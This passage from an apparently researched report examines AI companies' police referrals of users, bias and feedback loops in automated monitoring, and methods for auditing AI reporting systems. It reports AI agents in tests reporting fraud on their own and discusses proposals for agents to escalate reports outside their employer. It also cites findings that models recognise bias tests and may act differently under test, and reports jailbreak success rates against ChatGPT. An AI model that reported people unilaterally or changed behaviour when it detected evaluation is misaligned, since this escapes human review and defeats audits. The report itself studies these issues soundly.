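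If those dates are right, the police arrested him around June 20, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter it was reporting on. The other story is about cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida, which can be a serious crime without being a violent plot. The referral in the farmer's case may well have protected a child, but two cases chosen by the company can't show how often its referrals are right.

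OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI has promised anonymized examples and "relevant data", but it has not committed to publishing particular figures, such as referrals by country.

OpenAI is also adding responses that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, which gives these families a chance to deal with the problem themselves. Families that haven't linked accounts don't get this chance. Linking takes time and some technical confidence, and poorer families might do it less often, but OpenAI has published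 nothing on this.

### Anthropic's known referrals

Three of Anthropic's referrals in 2026 have become public. There are almost certainly others, since The American Prospect describes reports to police departments across the country as routine.

In the first case, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The following Tuesday morning, the company told the San Francisco police that he intended to kill its employees. It also banned his account. The man told *The San Francisco Standard*, a local news site, that he had been joking, and by September 4 he had not been arrested or charged. Anthropic had some reason for alarm, because days after the messages, security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

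The second case began early on September 26, according to the arrest report cited in TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026). A 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a team of reviewers read them, and the company informed the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. According to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026), she is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony. The maximum sentence in Florida is 15 years.

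Her explanation may matter legally because Florida's statute covers written threats that "may be viewed by another person", and a notebook kept in a drawer probably wouldn't qualify. Her chat may be covered only because Anthropic's staff can read what their software flags, in which case the monitoring that revealed the threat also helped make it a crime.

The third case is from South Korea. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that police went to the home of a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, after a tip from the FBI. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) gives more detail. On November 24 the man disliked one of Claude's answers and replied that he would blow up the company's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic immediately gave the FBI the message and his user information. Officers arrived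 on December 2, with a special operations unit standing by, and found no explosives. The man said he had been angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke, and the police closed the case on the spot.

In all three cases, the user had threatened Anthropic or the police. None involved a threat to a private person, such as a former partner or a neighbor. Anthropic may watch more closely for threats to itself, or journalists and sheriffs may be more likely to publicize such cases. If the company watches more closely, its referrals best protect organizations that already have security staff. OpenAI's referral of the Brazilian farmer, who had allegedly threatened his own child, suggests that monitoring can protect other people too.

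The police sometimes know less than the company's reviewers did. Anthropic refused to show the San Francisco police the man's messages, citing its policy. In Brazil, the farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. A reply can change the meaning of a message, for example by showing that the chatbot was helping someone write a story. Withholding the conversation protects the user's privacy but makes it harder for the police to recognize a false report. They have to rely on the company's summary or go to the person's home.

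What happens after a referral depends heavily on where the user lives. The Korean police left within the day, while authorities in Florida brought a felony charge and those in Brazil held a man for nearly eight weeks. The threats weren't equally serious, so the comparison is loose. But even if companies referred two groups at the same rate, mistaken referrals would do more harm to the group with harsher local police.

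### Rules that governments and researchers propose

Canada's Bill C-34 would enact a Digital Safety Act, establish a Digital Safety Commission, and introduce emergency measures and disclosure rules for chatbot services. In its October 2026 Charter Statement on the bill, the Department of Justice lists the rights the bill may affect under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, including freedom of expression, protection against unreasonable search, and equality.

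The Charter Statement also explains standards that would apply if Parliament added a duty to report threats. A law that affects people's liberty is overbroad if it catches conduct unrelated to its purpose, as a reporting duty might if it covered crime novelists. A law that authorizes a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. The Charter generally restrains the state, not private companies, so a user would have a stronger claim against a report required by law than against one a company chose to make.

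Supporters of tighter rules cite Tumbler Ridge, where a company saw warning signs that the police didn't and used its own private criteria to decide what to do about them. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has criticized the bill on privacy grounds. The basic privacy objection is that a service has to scan private chats to respond to emergencies in them, so a rule meant for a few dangerous users leads to monitoring everyone. This objection is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already scan nearly all accounts, than for smaller services that would have to start. Disclosure is the bill's most useful feature for anyone studying unequal reporting, because companies could no longer choose whether to publish a count.

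No enacted US law seems to require an AI company to report a user's threat of violence. The closest state laws concern suicide. New York (since November 2025) and California (since January 2026) require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as directing them to a crisis line. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how often they direct users to a crisis line, but not how often they call the police. California's law on the most advanced AI models requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which are failures or misuse of the models, but it doesn't create a general duty to report threatening users.

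New York University's Center on Tech Policy proposes a narrower standard than OpenAI's. A person would review every case, and companies would refer only threats that are credible, specific and imminent. OpenAI also requires a risk to be credible and imminent, but it no longer expects users to name a target, a method and a time.

The known cases suggest that requiring a threat to be "specific" would help less than it seems. Angry people often make specific threats that they don't mean, and some dangerous people never spell out a plan. The man in San Francisco named a person and a rifle, the woman in Florida a building and a gun, and the man in Namyangju a building and a way of delivering the bomb. Of the three, only the woman had been charged at last report. But the Tumbler Ridge account might well have failed the test, since OpenAI's reviewers found no credible and imminent planning in it.

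The decision to report would therefore depend mostly on whether a reviewer found the threat "credible". A threat to ship a bomb across the Pacific because of a bad answer from a chatbot isn't very credible, and a reviewer with the whole conversation could probably see that. But judging credibility involves judging the writer, and a reviewer might be influenced by dialect, spelling or signs of mental illness. A rule based on how specific a threat is relies less on such impressions, so it could make referrals more equal even if it missed some real threats.

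### What the cases can reveal about class and race

The published accounts give ages and home towns, and the Brazilian man's occupation, but not anyone's race or income. Even if they did, there are far too few cases to show whether reports fall unequally across groups. If a group made up half of Anthropic's users, all three people in the company's known cases would belong to it by chance one time in eight.

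The known cases are also a skewed sample. Journalists learned of the San Francisco referral from a police report and of the Florida one after an arrest. A police visit that ends with an explanation at the door usually leaves no public trace, so arrests are probably overrepresented among the known cases. These cases may also leave out the people with the least access to a lawyer or a journalist.

OpenAI's total isn't broken down by group. A breakdown would help, but a single quarter's figures could reveal only large disparities. If a group makes up 20% of users and the company refers everyone at the same rate, the group's share of 200 referrals would usually fall between about 14% and 26% by chance. At the top of that range, its members would appear to be referred 1.4 times as often as other users, so a real disparity of that size could easily be mistaken for chance. A breakdown also couldn't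 show whether a disparity was unwarranted.

OpenAI does compare groups in at least one related area. The model card OpenAI (2026) published in November for its classifier of child sexual abuse images has a section on demographic performance. Those results presumably concern the people in the pictures, not the users who upload them. OpenAI's description of how it monitors for violence mentions no comparison between groups.

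Individual cases can show how a mistaken report might come about. One person said he was joking, another that he was swearing at a machine, and a third that she was writing in her diary. At least the Korean case seems to have been a false report, and it passed through Anthropic and the FBI before anyone stopped it. The diary case is the most relevant to inequality because KFF found that Black, Hispanic and uninsured Americans are more likely than others to use AI for mental health advice. If diary-like messages cause many of the mistaken reports, these groups will probably face more than their share of them, even if every reviewer is fair.

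## Would AI reporting reproduce the existing disparities?

AI reporting would probably keep or widen the existing class gap in reporting at schools and benefits offices, where poor people are the most closely monitored. In consumer chat, the gap by income could shrink or reverse. In company finance, reports could shift toward well-paid people if employers let the reports leave the company and prosecutors acted on them. These predictions come from applying the formula for reports per head one stage at a time.

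### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Groups A and B each have 100,000 people, and 100 people in each group (0.1%) are doing something that warrants a report. An AI monitor covers 60% of A and 30% of B. It flags 80% of the guilty people it covers and 0.1% of the innocent ones, and human reviewers forward every flag. The last column shows the results if the monitor instead flags 0.2% of the innocent people it covers in A.

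| | Group B | Group A | Group A, more mistaken flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| People observed | 30,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Correct reports | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Mistaken reports | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| All reports | 54 | 108 | 168 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 44% | 44% | 29% |

Group A gets twice as many reports as B even when the monitor applies the same criteria to everyone, and A's innocent members are twice as likely to be reported. Group B is harmed too, because the monitor misses 76 of its 100 wrongdoers, compared with 52 in A. If the wrongdoing is child abuse, more of B's children go without help.

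The higher rate of mistaken flags adds one error for every 1,000 innocent people observed, which a reviewer might never notice. Yet A now gets about three times as many reports as B, and an innocent person in A is four times as likely to be reported as one in B.

Competent review would remove only part of this disparity. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the mistaken flags and 10% of the correct ones, group A would get about 55 reports and group B about 25, so the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 2.2. Review removes most of the effect of biased judgment, but not the effect of unequal monitoring.

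### Which stages AI would change

AI differs from human reporters most in whose behavior it is exposed to. Chatbots are exposed more to better-off adults, school software to pupils who have no computer of their own, and workplace agents to professionals. AI could therefore widen the disparities in human reporting in some settings and reverse them in others.

AI doesn't change how much wrongdoing there is before anyone reports it, but the organization that sets up a monitor chooses which wrongdoing to look for. The best evidence that this choice matters comes from tax audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS doesn't know taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods, and found that the IRS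 audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS's main program for auditing these claimants looks for people who claim too much in credits. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate a program that looked for the largest amounts of unpaid tax of any kind. It would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants, because the people hiding the most business income were disproportionately not Black. It would also have detected more unpaid tax, though each audit would have cost more.

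In the formula, w therefore depends on what the organization counts as wrongdoing. An agent that checks a warehouse's records for stolen stock will find a different group of wrongdoers than one that checks the same records for unpaid overtime.

It is unclear whether AI would widen or narrow disparities at the flagging stage. In tests, language models showed little bias based on names alone but a persistent bias against African American English, so an AI monitor might treat some Black users more fairly than a person would and others less fairly. Apparently nobody has tested this directly by giving human reporters and current models the same suspicious cases while varying the family's race and income.

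Human review has narrowed disparities that software alone would have widened, at least in the child protection agencies of Allegheny County and Colorado. An AI agent that contacts the police on its own would lose that benefit.

### How old reports shape new ones

Reports also become records used to train later systems. Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime data to choose which areas officers should patrol.

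In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac fed drug crime records from Oakland, California, into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. They compared the areas it flagged with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was about equally common among racial groups and fairly evenly spread across the city. But police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-White, low-income neighborhoods as elsewhere. The algorithm flagged areas with many past arrests, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents.

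Lum and Isaac then simulated a year in which officers found 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. Each day's discoveries went into the next day's forecast, and the forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the places the algorithm had already picked. Lum writes in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this would happen even if the original records were representative. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions for any police force.

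*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop mathematically, using an urn with red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the area of that color and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same color. They can't add balls for the area they didn't visit, so the mix of balls partly reflects where they patrolled.

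If the two areas have the same crime rate, the mix of balls settles at a value that depends on the starting mix and on chance. Suppose an AI monitor started with the 108 reports about A and 54 about B from the worked example, then divided its attention in proportion to past reports. Ensign and colleagues' result implies that A's share of the attention would settle near 67%, most likely between 59% and 74%, and the monitor would never detect that the two groups behave identically.

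When two areas have unequal crime rates, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. At rates of 10% and 11%, that area has only 52% of the crime. Mistaken reports can have the same effect if the system counts them as discoveries. When the monitor in the worked example flags more innocent people in A, it reports 0.28% of the people it observes there and 0.18% of those it observes in B, so all of its monitoring would eventually move to A. Real systems have more than two groups and other sources of data, so few would reach that extreme, but a small bias in judgment can make a stable gap grow.

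### When the loop fails to start

The loop is much weaker if a large share of the data comes from people whose reports don't depend on where the system looks. In Ensign and colleagues' formula, if residents' calls and patrols' discoveries have equal weight, the area with 11% crime gets 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. If the calls have only a tenth of the weight, that area gets 62%. These figures assume that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate. In simulations of PredPol, which is more complicated than the urn model, the loop persisted even with many calls from residents.

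A randomized trial in Los Angeles fits this explanation. Each day, officers in three police divisions got a map of 20 small target areas, and it was decided at random whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose them. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report themselves. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but so did crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

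The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have been biased in the same way. It also switched between them from day to day, so it couldn't show what the algorithm would do over several years. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that several of the original 2015 study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol. Brantingham and colleagues themselves warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if police give such software data on arrests or discretionary crimes instead.

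Victims' reports have their own bias, because people in some areas are less willing to call the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which software neglected districts where victims seldom reported crime, regardless of how much crime occurred there. An AI monitor that learned from complaints could likewise overlook victims who don't complain.

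A system can also correct for watching some groups more closely than others. Ensign and colleagues propose that if police spend 90% of their time in one area, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there. In their simulations, this brought patrols roughly back in line with true crime rates. An organization running an AI monitor could do the same if it recorded how closely the monitor watched each group.

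A monitor that already scans everyone can't scan one group more, so no feedback loop can arise at that stage. OpenAI and Anthropic scan nearly all accounts, so their loop would have to start later. It could start if a company trained a new classifier on its reviewers' past decisions, or watched people longer after a first flag, as Anthropic's person-of-interest process does. If old reports affect neither how closely people are watched nor how classifiers are trained, there is no loop.

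Human institutions can also create feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found a feedback loop in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions of the simulation, patrols drifted toward White neighborhoods. A feedback loop amplifies any imbalance in the records, so it may not always work against minorities.

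### The case for optimism

People report inconsistently. Pediatricians, for example, disagree widely about what "reasonable suspicion" means, so a family's chance of being reported depends on which doctor they see. A single model could apply one threshold to every family and wouldn't get tired. Its developer could measure its mistakes on thousands of test cases and correct them in every copy at once, which isn't possible with teachers or doctors. If all of this worked, AI would report fewer innocent poor people, and agents with access to company accounts would report more rich people for crimes that teachers, nurses and patrol officers never see.

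A uniform threshold would make reporting less random, but it wouldn't make it more equal if the model overestimated how likely one group was to have done wrong. The IRS selects claimants for audit largely automatically and without knowing their race, yet it audits Black claimants far more often. Language models also don't have a fixed threshold in practice, since how readily they reported in tests changed drastically with their instructions.

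An AI's lack of fatigue probably matters less. Fatigue adds to inequality only if tired people rely more on stereotypes, which the studies of human reporters did not test. A tireless monitor also reads more, which increases exposure.

The argument that developers can correct software is stronger, but Amsterdam's experience shows how hard this can be. The city built Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, with only 15 inputs, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes how the city hired consultants, audited the model for bias and asked welfare recipients for advice. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city revised the model after tests revealed bias, then dropped the project after some bias, including against women, remained in a live pilot. Optimists can fairly reply that the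 city found the problem during a pilot and stopped, and few agencies have tested their human caseworkers as thoroughly.

Better software also doesn't necessarily increase scrutiny of the rich. Emily Black (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, found that more flexible machine-learning methods for choosing tax audits shifted them from high-income to middle-income taxpayers, compared with simpler models. Focusing narrowly on the return on each audit could also make the system less fair across income groups. Cheap cases tend to involve people with simple finances, so a company or agency that wants quick results from an AI monitor may end up pursuing those cases.

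The optimists' best argument is that agents have access to company files, and agents in tests did report corporate fraud. But companies decide what their agents may do. *Whistleblowing and the machine* argues that producers of AI systems would resist letting them report on the producer because it would cost money, end producers' information advantage over users, and create a channel that hackers could exploit. The paper proposes that an agent normally report inside the company first, then to an independent auditor and a regulator, though urgent cases could skip the internal step. This would keep some control over mistaken accusations without leaving the employer in charge of every report, but companies would probably adopt it only if a law required them to.

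### The case for pessimism

Pessimists can accept that an AI judges each case better than a tired caseworker and still expect a worse result overall. Software makes it easier to look for suspicious behavior, so organizations will monitor people they would never have bothered to watch. Copies of one model repeat the same mistake everywhere. A model that reads someone's file also reads any biased reports already in it. The police who respond may also treat some groups more harshly than others.

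The scale of automated searches is already an issue in policing. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) describes an American Civil Liberties Union report on software that searches license-plate records for suspicious journeys. A woman on a road trip from Virginia said an officer stopped her for staying too long in the left lane, then told her that a scan had found "suspicious travel patterns". Officers have long used plate readers to find known suspects, but this software looks for new ones among everyone who drives past a camera.

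Human review and a high threshold for reporting have so far contained the problem for chatbots. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 800 million users would produce 800,000 mistaken flags, whereas OpenAI made a little over 200 police referrals in a quarter. The danger is that companies will remove the reviewers to save money, or that a reporting duty will make reviewers pass on anything doubtful.

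When AI systems share the same errors, their mistaken reports fall on fewer people. Suppose ten human reporters each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging an innocent family. About 10% of families would face at least one mistaken report, but very few would face several. If ten copies of one model have the same 1% error rate but always make the same mistakes, only 1% of families would face mistaken reports, but each would face ten. The total number of mistaken reports is the same in both cases. If the model's errors correlate with dialect or signs of poverty, they will fall repeatedly on the same people, who will look more suspicious with each report.

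Agreement between monitors would then be weak evidence of guilt. For N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, statisticians calculate:

Equivalent number of independent forecasters = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.70 among copies of one small model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were hardly better than ten. With different models, the correlation fell to 0.40, and ten forecasters were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The models were choosing between true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions, which may have increased the correlation.

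Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random.

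Random choice is a poor baseline, however, because some applicants were unsuitable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how the analyst defines independence, and that a different definition can reduce the estimate almost to zero. Human reporters also share prejudices. The concern about shared errors is reasonable, but there is no good estimate of whether AI monitors would share more errors about suspects than teachers and doctors do.

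Biased records have a clearer effect. Allegheny County's tool gives higher scores to families with earlier reports, including false ones. A language model reading the same file might do better, because it could take into account that investigators had dismissed the earlier reports. Or it might count the reports against the family anyway. A simple test would be to give a model the same incident with and without a history of unfounded reports.

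Authorities also respond differently to different crimes, which would limit how far AI reporting could shift punishment toward the rich. In the first half of fiscal year 2025, federal prosecutors filed charges in 24% of the white-collar cases that investigators referred to them, compared with 57% of drug cases and 65% of all cases, according to TRAC's *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025). Only 44 of the 4,332 white-collar prosecutions in 2024 included charges against a corporation. Favoritism doesn't explain all of the difference, because fraud is hard to prove and its suspects often have good lawyers.

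The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors were on course for a little over 4,000 white-collar cases in the 2026 fiscal year, half the number of 20 years earlier. The Justice Department's Fraud Section had a "record-setting 2025", according to the department's *Criminal Division's Fraud Section Announces Historic Year Accomplishments* (2026), but it is one specialist unit, and the national total covers prosecutors' offices across the country. AI agents could give prosecutors better evidence, but if prosecutors lack the staff or the will to use it, more reports about executives won't lead to many more charges.

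### Four settings compared

The relative strength of these arguments depends on where the AI works. The table gives the likely effect compared with human reporting in the same setting.

| Setting | Whose activity the AI mostly sees | Who can stop a mistaken report | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Younger and better-off adults, and people who confide in chatbots | The AI company's reviewers | Smaller or reversed gap by income, perhaps a wider one by race |
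| School | Pupils who depend on school devices | The software company and school officials | Wider gap by class |
| Benefits office | Claimants, most of them poor | Caseworkers | Same gap by class or a wider one |
| Company finance | Managers and professionals | Mostly the employer | Reversed gap if reports reach an independent authority |

In consumer chat, the stages may have opposing effects on disparities. Higher-income adults use chatbots more, but Black adults are more likely than White adults to use them for mental health advice. Under the invented rates used earlier, that difference gave Black adults about 1.5 times as many mistaken flags as White adults. If dialect bias raised the rate for Black adults by 30%, the ratio would be almost two, about the same as the Black–White ratio in child protection investigations.

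However, AI reports usually add to human reports rather than replace them, and OpenAI makes very few referrals compared with the number of reports that child protection agencies receive. Even if every referral concerned a rich person, the overall pattern of who gets reported would hardly change.

Devices in the home could change exposure more. *Whistleblowing and the machine* discusses a smart house that calls the police when it detects marijuana smoke from a teenager's room. In Oakland, drug use was spread across the city but arrests were concentrated in poor areas, so sensors in every home would probably make drug reports more equal by reporting many more people. The paper instead argues for very strong privacy in the home.

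AI seems most likely to worsen disparities in schools, because teachers already see nearly all children. Suppose teachers report ten in every 1,000 pupils, rich or poor, and monitoring software adds another ten per 1,000 poor pupils and five per 1,000 rich ones. The rates were equal before the software, but now poor pupils are reported a third more often than rich ones. A school could avoid some of this disparity by switching off the software outside school hours.

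Automated fraud checks on benefits mainly affect people with low incomes, and they could also repeat past bias in who gets referred. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a benefit for people with low incomes. DWP made 1.4 million of these payments in 2024–25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It trained the model on past claims and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. If staff used to refer one group too readily, the model could learn to do the same. The model sends its flags to DWP's own caseworkers, who review each one, rather than to an outside authority.

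An internal DWP analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP later promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* After seeing confidential data, the IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, accepted that nationality is not one of the model's risk factors. But other inputs can stand in for nationality, as they can for race in Allegheny County. DWP could weaken the feedback loop by investigating some claims at random and training the model on those results, as Elzayn and colleagues did with random tax audits.

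People report so little wrongdoing in company finance that even a modest number of AI reports could matter. Who gets reported depends on who controls the reporting channel. An agent that checks expense claims for the finance director will mostly catch employees who pad their travel costs, but the same agent could also catch the director if it could report directly to an outside auditor.

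## Audits that could detect unequal reporting

An AI system can pass one audit and fail another because each audit tests only part of the formula for reports per person. In that formula, E is the share of a group that the system observes, s is the share of guilty people it flags, f is the share of innocent people it flags, and h is the share of flags that reviewers forward.

| Audit | What the auditor compares | Term | Data needed | Main blind spot |
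|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Decisions on cases that differ only in a sign of group membership | s and f | Invented cases and access to the system | Who gets monitored |
| Outcome test | How often each group's reports prove justified | The threshold behind s, f and h | Results of past reports | Differences in risk, and bias in the results |
| Log audit | Flagged and unflagged conversations | s and f | Private logs and people to read them | Rare missed cases |
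| Exposure audit | The people monitored and the whole population | E | Account records and surveys | What happens after monitoring |
| Review audit | Reviewers' decisions with and without group cues | h | Past flags and reviewers' time | Bias in what gets flagged |

### Paired tests

A paired test submits the same case twice and changes one indicator of group membership, such as a name, dialect, address or income. An auditor could write a message in which a father admits to shaking his son, sign some copies with names more common among Black Americans and others with names more common among White Americans, and compare how often the monitor flags each version. The auditor needs both guilty and innocent cases to measure how often the monitor flags the guilty (s) and the innocent (f).

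The number of cases depends on how often the system flags people. If the flag rates are p₁ and p₂, and each version uses a separate sample of cases:

Cases per version = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

| Flag rates | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
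| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The system flags one group twice as often as the other in every row, but the auditor needs far more cases when flags are rare. An audit needs the fewest cases if they are ambiguous, because a monitor flags more of them. In the vignette experiment, names also made the most difference to people when cases were ambiguous. The auditor would still have to find out how common such cases are among real users.

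Large tests are affordable if the system only reads short texts. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* produced about 24,000 pairs by matching each of 6,007 real job postings with four pairs of invented résumés. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) paid commercial providers between $0.07 and $6.81, depending on the model, for about 3,120 answers. At those prices, the 47,000 answers needed for the last row would cost roughly $1 to $100. Testing an agent that searches files and sends email would cost more.

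Writing more stories gives an audit stronger evidence than repeating a few stories thousands of times. Young and Matthews wrote six stories themselves for part of their study. Even if all six had shown a difference in the same direction, chance alone would produce that result two times in 64, or about 3%, which is weak evidence in a study that makes many comparisons.

Submitting both versions of the same case can reduce the number of cases an audit needs. About 800 pairs would be enough to tell a 1% reporting rate from a 2% rate if the system always gave the same answer to the same text and the cue only ever made a report more likely. Language models are less consistent, so an audit would need more pairs.

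### Separating bias from noise

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each of 16 invented medical cases through an AI agent ten times without changing anything. Two runs of the same case led to different decisions in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which they gave the agent no criteria. A monitor with vague instructions to look for "credible" threats might be similarly inconsistent.

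This noise means that auditors shouldn't just count the pairs that get different decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

Expected share of pairs with different decisions = N + d²

When two versions of a case differ only in the suspect's group, they get different decisions at a rate of N + d². N is how often two runs of the same version get different decisions, averaged over both versions, and d is the gap between the groups' chances of a report. Suppose an agent reports an ambiguous case 30% of the time when the suspect is rich and 40% when the suspect is poor. Two runs of the same version differ 42% of the time for the rich suspect and 48% for the poor one, so N is 45%. A run with the rich suspect and a run with the poor one differ 46% of the time, so a ten-point gap in reporting raises the rate of disagreement by only one point.

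The direction of the differences is much more informative. The agent reports only the poor suspect in 28% of pairs and only the rich one in 18%. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance. About 360 pairs would usually be enough to detect this one.

Setting a model to always choose its most likely answer doesn't reliably remove the noise. It did so in three of four small models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but not in one they accessed through a company's servers. An audit that uses this setting also tests a different system from the one in use, unless the real monitor has the same setting.

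Comparing many groups at once can create a false disparity. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* treated the spread among six groups' scores as substantial because it was about 2.4 times the difference between two repeat runs, but chance explained nearly all of that ratio.

An auditor who finds no bias should check that the test could have found some. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* planted disparities of known size in its data. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. An auditor could similarly alter a copy of the monitor to flag one group slightly more often, then check whether the paired test detects the difference.

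Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, models that saw identical applications under different names side by side always ranked them equally. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality. An auditor should therefore submit each version of a case in a separate session, mixed with ordinary cases. If the model must choose between suspects, the auditor should also vary their order, because candidates at the top of the list in the paper gained at least as much as any racial group did.

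### Cues that can't vary alone

Changing a sign of race often changes a sign of class too. *AgentFairBench* checked the names it used and found that perceived social class closely followed the race each name signaled. An address can reveal race, income and the local crime rate at once.

Income is even harder to isolate, because it can be part of the evidence. A parent who leaves a child alone because she can't afford a babysitter is in a different situation from a rich parent who does the same thing. People can reasonably disagree about whether a fair monitor would treat the two alike, and the auditor has to settle that question before deciding which differences count as bias.

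Translating a message into a dialect changes its words and may accidentally make it blunter. One remedy is to add a third version in another regional dialect or with spelling mistakes. If the monitor also flags that version more often, it may be reacting to unfamiliar English in general. Bellibatlu and colleagues include versions with a sham attribute and a rare word for a similar reason.

Auditors should test several cues to a person's group, such as names and dialect, because the choice of cue can determine the result. Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue changed models' answers across a set of questions. The changes from different lists of Black names correlated at about 0.99, but the changes from dialect correlated with those from other cues at only about 0.49. An auditor who used only names could therefore miss that a model treats dialect speakers worse.

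Stating race openly in a prompt can make a model less likely to choose between people. Baldwin (2025), in *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, asked models which of two pupils should get a mathematics prize. When the prompt stated the pupils' race, GPT-3.5 was less likely to choose a pupil and more likely to comment that race was irrelevant. When only names signaled race, it chose the Black pupil in about two thirds of its decisions, although the pupils' scores were equal. GPT-4 showed no clear preference.

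### Testing the whole system

A test of an agent should let it act. *AgentFairBench* tests decisions, but its agents never use a tool, and a model that asks for more information gets none before it decides. To test reporting, an auditor could give an agent a working email account, files to search and a fake police contact, all in an isolated environment. The auditor should record what the agent reads and alleges, as well as whether it sends a report, because an agent might report rich and poor suspects equally often but search the poor suspects' files more thoroughly.

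The auditor should also test the product that people use. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) got ChatGPT to produce harmful content in 62% of attempts through its API and 38% through its app. The app may have had better safeguards, but it also often ran a different model. In Young and Matthews' study, the same patient got the higher opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its configuration, so a company can't assume that an audit of one version covers the next.

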